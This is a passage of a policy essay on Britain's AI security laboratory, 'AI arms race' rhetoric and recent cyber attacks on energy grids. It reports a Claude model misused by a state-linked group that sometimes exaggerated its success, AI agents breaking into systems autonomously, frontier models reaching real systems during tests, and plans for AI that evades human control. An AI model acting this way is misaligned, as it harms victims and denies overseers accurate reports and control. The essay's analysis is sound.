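Poland offers a better test of what Russian hackers could do to a NATO country. On 29 December 2025, in snow and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, every affected farm had a device that accepted remote logins from the internet without a second form of authentication. The attackers then used default passwords to reach the controllers connecting each farm to the grid operator, and loaded corrupted software onto the controllers or deleted their files.

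The operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software stopped a program that was already destroying files on more than 100 machines. No customers lost electricity, so the recovery consisted of repairing equipment.

There was also an attack on a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed that this attack shut down a steam turbine and interrupted electricity generation. The plant's operators responded quickly, the outage was short, and heat supplies continued. The attackers got in through a private mobile network configured to let any device on it communicate with any other. According to CERT Polska, this configuration is common in Poland and widely used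 elsewhere, so the attack is relevant to other countries too.

Experts disagree about how close Poland came to a blackout. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. Researchers cited in ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* agreed that the attack was too small to cause a nationwide blackout, but thought it could have seriously disturbed the grid's frequency. A grid must continuously match supply and demand to keep its frequency steady, and a large disturbance can make equipment disconnect itself and spread the failure. CERT Polska's assessment deserves more weight for this attack because it is based on the actual farms and that day's conditions. The researchers' warning applies better to an attack on several times as many sites.

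The attribution is also disputed, though mainly over which Russian agency was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska blamed Static Tundra, a group with suspected links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group. Miller's *Russian government hackers blamed for major recent cyberattack on Polish energy grid* (2026) reports that ESET suspected Sandworm.

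AI had a small part in the campaign. In a coordinated attack on a manufacturing company that day, the hackers used a file-destroying script with a function that CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote. The function was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only parts of each file, but was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

### Caracas and a small British power station

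A 2026 case involved the United States rather than Russia. Caracas lost power on 3 January as American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated*, unnamed American officials told the New York Times that hackers had cut the power and restored it to most of the city within minutes, but areas near the military base where Maduro was seized had none for up to three days. However, Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports physical damage to at least three substations, which experts said could by itself explain the outages.

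Hurel returned to the subject after the raid in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, where she argues that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, which would make it easier to disrupt but the results harder to control. She adds that cyber operations are difficult to scale and that bombing infrastructure is more certain. This is a fuller technical argument than the critics gave in 2024. If the American officials are right, a capable state can black out much of a capital by hacking, at least briefly, so cutting power to "millions" is possible. The Venezuelan blackout would still be a poor guide to what Russia could do to a well-maintained grid.

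In July 2026, a cyber attack took a small British power station offline for four days. The Telegraph blamed hackers linked to Iran, but the government has not attributed the attack to anyone, as Stan reported in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026). The plant was reportedly a "peaker", which typically runs for only a few hours a week when demand is high. The attack had no noticeable effect on the electricity supply, according to Zorz in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). James Griffiths, a former GCHQ adviser, asked how closely the plant was connected to the rest of the network and whether the attackers could have moved further, but no answer has been made public.

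A larger British blackout is possible. In August 2019 a lightning strike and the near-simultaneous loss of several generators led the grid's automatic protection to disconnect about 1.1 million customers, and the network companies reconnected them all within about 45 minutes. An attacker who could trip enough generators at once might produce something similar. But the attacker would have to break into several large sites undetected and act at all of them together, and no Russian group is publicly known to have done this in Britain. The fast recovery in 2019 also supports what Marks said about resilience, although engineers would probably take longer if an attacker had also wrecked their control systems.

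Russia would also have to be willing to try. One reason to hesitate, which RUSI mentions, is that a devastating attack on national infrastructure could trigger NATO's mutual defence clause. That probably deters the largest attacks, but it did not prevent the attacks in Poland, which CERT Polska compared to arson.

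## Whether "AI arms race" and the laboratory fitted the problem

The experts who argued over the power cuts said little about the laboratory or the "new AI arms race" that McFadden gave as the reason for it. Most of the trade press repeated the press release, and even people who follow AI risk closely largely missed the news.

Some news coverage introduced errors when repeating the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Launches AI Security Lab to Combat Russian Cyber Threats* reported that the laboratory would build cyber defence tools and help intelligence agencies produce more useful data. In the press release, McFadden had said only that AI could do these things. The magazine also named Russia and North Korea as Britain's rivals in the race, though McFadden never said who was in it. TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’* used the phrase in its headline but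 did not examine what it meant.

The trade site Telecoms.com was more sceptical. Its report the next day, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024), called the announcement "somewhat vague" about the threats from AI and said the AI Safety Institute seemed to do much of the same work. It also described the launch as a tacit admission that global promises of responsible AI were "little more than hot air", citing the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, pledged to cooperate on AI safety.

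The complaint about vagueness was fair, since McFadden did not say what the laboratory would do about the AI use he attributed to North Korea. The point about Bletchley is weaker, because neither Russia nor North Korea signed the declaration and so their hackers were not breaking it. A government can reasonably want an agreement with some countries and protection against others.

### The overlap with the AI Safety Institute

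The two bodies have different stated roles. The AI Security Institute (AISI), as it is now called, tests models before their release, advises governments on AI and funds outside research. LASR's aims include helping organisations to use AI securely and bringing security research to market. Finding out whether a new model could break into computer networks unaided would be AISI's job. A hospital worried that someone had tampered with its diagnostic software would get more from LASR's research.

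But LASR and AISI both work on the use of AI in cyber attacks and on safeguards against misuse, and the overlap became more obvious in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave AISI its present name. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the institute's staff concentrated on serious risks "with security implications", such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. He named LASR as one of the institute's partners but did not explain who would do what.

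An MP had already asked the government in December 2024 what assessment it had made of the laboratory's potential for the public and private sectors. Vallance's reply, in Parallel Parliament, contains no assessment. He said that AISI, LASR and the NCSC were "coordinating where there are shared objectives", conceding some overlap, and that their collaboration would help with global AI governance.

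Earlier that month, Doughty had given a similarly general answer to an MP's question about the defence review. He said the laboratory would "inform many aspects of government's work", according to Parallel Parliament. The MP's question quoted the press release's title, including the words "AI arms race". Neither minister used the phrase in reply.

### Arms races and patching races

In the study of international relations, "arms race" has a narrower meaning than rivalry over technology. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *Arms Races* (1958), defined it as a competitive peacetime build-up of armaments by two states or alliances with conflicting aims or mutual fears. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, had earlier modelled the process mathematically, with each side arming faster the more weapons the other has and more slowly as its own weapons become a burden. In his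 model, the race runs out of control if the two sides' reactions to each other outweigh the restraint of cost.

Both accounts require each side to be reacting to the other. McFadden offered no evidence that Britain's adversaries were building up AI weapons because of what Britain and its allies were doing, or the other way round, so he did not show that there was an arms race in this sense. His North Korean example would be a reason to improve defences even if no country was reacting to any other.

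People in cyber security often use "arms race" more loosely, to mean that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, and the phrase makes more sense in that use. An NCSC assessment of AI's effects up to 2027, published in May 2025, said that system owners "already face a race" to fix known flaws before attackers exploit them, and it expected AI to shorten the time they had. When a software company publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. AI can help them work out how to exploit it on machines that don't yet have the fix, so defenders who work no faster than they did last year fall behind.

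But the competitors in this race are very different from the ones McFadden described. They might be a gang looking for unpatched servers and the council or factory that owns them. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the same assessment said that only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own AI models for attack, while most others would use off-the-shelf models.

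Several researchers had objected to the phrase years before McFadden used it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race, even if no race existed, could make governments less willing to cooperate and developers more willing to cut corners on safety. Heather Roff argued in *The frame problem* (2019) that the term misdescribes competition over a technology with mostly civilian uses and could itself worsen relations between states. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), compared AI to electricity rather than to a weapon and argued that military spending on it did not fit the usual definition of an arms race. He still worried that armed forces might rush systems into service without proper testing.

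None of them was responding to this speech, which came years later, and their objections apply better to its wording than to the laboratory. Research into how AI systems fail is close to the opposite of cutting corners, and ten doctoral students in Oxford making models harder to tamper with pose little threat to a rival. Harm to cooperation is more plausible, though probably small in this case. A single phrase in a speech to NATO allies was unlikely to change Russia's view of Britain. It could have had more effect on Britain's dealings with China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration and which McFadden also named as a threat.

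### Who came after North Korea

Other states had already followed North Korea when McFadden predicted that they would. In February 2024, nine months before the speech, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models. The Russian group, which Western governments identify with Unit 26165 of the GRU, had used them to research satellite communications and radar, and for help with simple programming. Microsoft had not yet seen any significant attack that relied on a language model.

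In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported an attack that used AI. Emails sent to Ukrainian officials carried malicious software called LAMEHUG, which sent written requests to an openly available Chinese language model, received computer commands in return, and used them to collect files and information about the infected machine. The team attributed the attack with moderate confidence to the same GRU unit. Having a model write the commands can make malware harder to recognise, because the commands are not in the program itself, but any competent hacker could have written the ones LAMEHUG used.

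CERT Polska thinks a language model helped to write the file-destroying script used in the Polish attacks that December. The script was slow and gives a similar impression. Russia was using AI by then, as McFadden expected, but these cases do not suggest that AI had made Russia much more dangerous.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the AI looked for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through the victims' networks and analysed what it found. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic added that the model sometimes exaggerated its success, for instance by claiming to have found passwords that did not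 work, so the hackers had to check its results.

This was far closer to what McFadden had in mind than North Korea's experiments were. But it fits poorly with the idea of rival states developing their own AI weapons, because the attackers used an American company's commercial product. The company could watch what they did and close their accounts, so the developer's monitoring was the most important defence in this case.

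The public evidence on states is thinner for 2026, partly because criminals and states now use some of the same tools. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a program that lets AI agents carry out attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Artex was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects China and Russia to be using AI "routinely" in their cyber operations by 2028, which implies that the agency did not think their use was routine yet.

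### More attacks through old weaknesses

For most of this period the NCSC was more cautious than McFadden. In its first major assessment of the subject, in January 2024, it called AI's impact on the threat "uneven" and said better defences using AI would offset some of it. It assumed no significant breakthrough in AI. By September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

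That changed within weeks. On 24 November 2026, three NCSC officials wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security testers developed these frameworks to find holes in their clients' defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models, or with access to better models bought from illegal resellers. Some victims suffered outages and others lost control of their systems. Neither Johnson nor Martin gives a figure for the rise, so its size is hard to judge.

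Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, presented at a conference by an analyst from the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that were handing more decisions to AI in this way.

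Even so, the NCSC officials stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks they had seen. The agents also leave many traces because they try everything at once, but the officials warned that future tools might leave fewer. The agency's annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

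McFadden was therefore right that adversaries would turn to AI, and events have given critics of arms-race language little support on that point. But the remedy in his speech that best matched these attacks was the least exciting one, telling businesses to look after their own security. A company that has left a known flaw open for two years needs to install the fix, which requires no new research. LASR's work on protecting AI models would have done little for the Argentine victim, whose weak point was an ordinary database.

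There are two reasons not to overstate this. The first is that the most capable models may soon find flaws for which no fix exists. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. AISI had not planted a flaw in the test network for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The second reason is that companies have been giving AI agents access to their own systems, and an attacker who can manipulate such an agent may not need to break in. LASR's research is much more useful against this kind of attack.

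NCSC officials have also not settled whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. David Chismon, one of the three who reported the rise, argued in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, at least for now, because automated defences were not mature enough to rely on. The annual review in November said that the "structural advantage" would remain with defenders, who control their own systems and can change them. The two claims are compatible if using the advantage takes time and money, which many small organisations lack.

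### £8.22 million and what followed

LASR's entire first round of funding, £8.22 million, was tiny for a contribution to an arms race. It was about an eighth of the £66 million that DSIT gave AISI for the financial year 2025 to 2026 (DSIT, 2025). DSIT planned to give AISI another £60 million a year after that until 2030, simply to keep it running at its current size. If McFadden believed that Britain was racing hostile states for control of a decisive technology, the size of LASR's funding is hard to explain.

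The funding looks more sensible as money to start a research programme. Academics can study how to attack and defend models without building a frontier AI system, and a new partnership with no staff could not have spent £60 million well in its first year. The rhetoric, which was too grand for the project, deserves more criticism than the project's size.

By May 2025 the first round of funding had paid for the ten Oxford doctorates, nine researchers at the Turing Institute and work at eight other universities, according to McFadden (2025) in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*. McFadden announced another £7 million for the following financial year, which brought total government commitments to £15.22 million. AISI has put about the same amount into outside research grants alone.

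The laboratory's first programme, LASR Validate, opened for applications at the end of December 2024 and helped six small companies test and improve their products. They included Fendr, which monitors what employees put into AI tools to prevent leaks of confidential data; Syncrosis, which detects poisoned inputs meant to mislead a model; and eCora, which runs software in a sealed environment so that it can operate safely on an untrusted machine (LASR, 2024). These products are useful to a bank or a hospital, and their usefulness doesn't depend on a threat from Russian hackers.

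In May 2025 Cisco, the American networking company, became the first technology company to join the laboratory. It was to run challenges around the country and build a demonstrator in north-west England. Its arrival was the first public test of the catalytic model, under which the University of Oxford had expected the government's money to attract "substantial" support from industry. Cisco's *Strengthening AI Security* promises expertise and collaboration but mentions no sum, and McFadden gave none. According to Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*, Cisco and the government later sponsored a scheme for start-ups working on AI supply chains. Some private support has therefore come, but nobody outside the partnership can tell whether it is substantial.

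LASR's *Advancing knowledge. Driving growth. Securing the future of AI* lists the laboratory's 2026 calls for proposals on the security of AI agents, the computing infrastructure that AI runs on, and AI supply chains. To its credit, the laboratory issued the call on agents in January, months before a series of incidents made agents a prominent political issue.

Larger sums went to programmes other than LASR. In October 2026 the government set out about £600 million, mostly for defence against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that AISI received an extra £120 million. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported another £130 million for AI cyber defence, almost sixteen times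 LASR's first round. That matches the combined cost of two NCSC projects that Martin describes, a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and the £60 million first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. With this money the government was at last paying for defenders to keep pace with attackers, as McFadden had said Britain needed to do.

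### From rival states to autonomous agents

By then, ministers had largely turned from hostile states to AI systems themselves. McFadden had moved away from the "arms race" within six months, and did not use the phrase in his May 2025 speech in Manchester, soon after cyber attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. He blamed those attacks on organised crime, and his main message was that cyber security could create jobs and exports. He now presented LASR as a way to "accelerate innovation" as well as to protect the country.

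He still spoke of Russian aggression and described China as well on its way to becoming a "cyber superpower". But he also said that cutting economic ties with China was "not an option" and that Britain should engage with China where that served British interests. This position is more careful than that of the London speech, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of an arms race. The only race he mentioned was the space race, as an example of how competition can speed up innovation.

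Kyle had already raised a different concern in February 2025, when he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. That concern became much more pressing in the summer of 2026, after models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, and no foreign state was responsible.

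On 12 October the government responded with the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with AI systems that evade human control. It would also look at how organisations should report near misses. The NCSC and AISI would work out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

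Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he wanted Britain to be among the hardest countries to attack using AI, a goal McFadden would have shared. But he also told AI companies they should not release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. A government that took the arms race literally would struggle to give that advice, because holding back a powerful system lets a rival get ahead.
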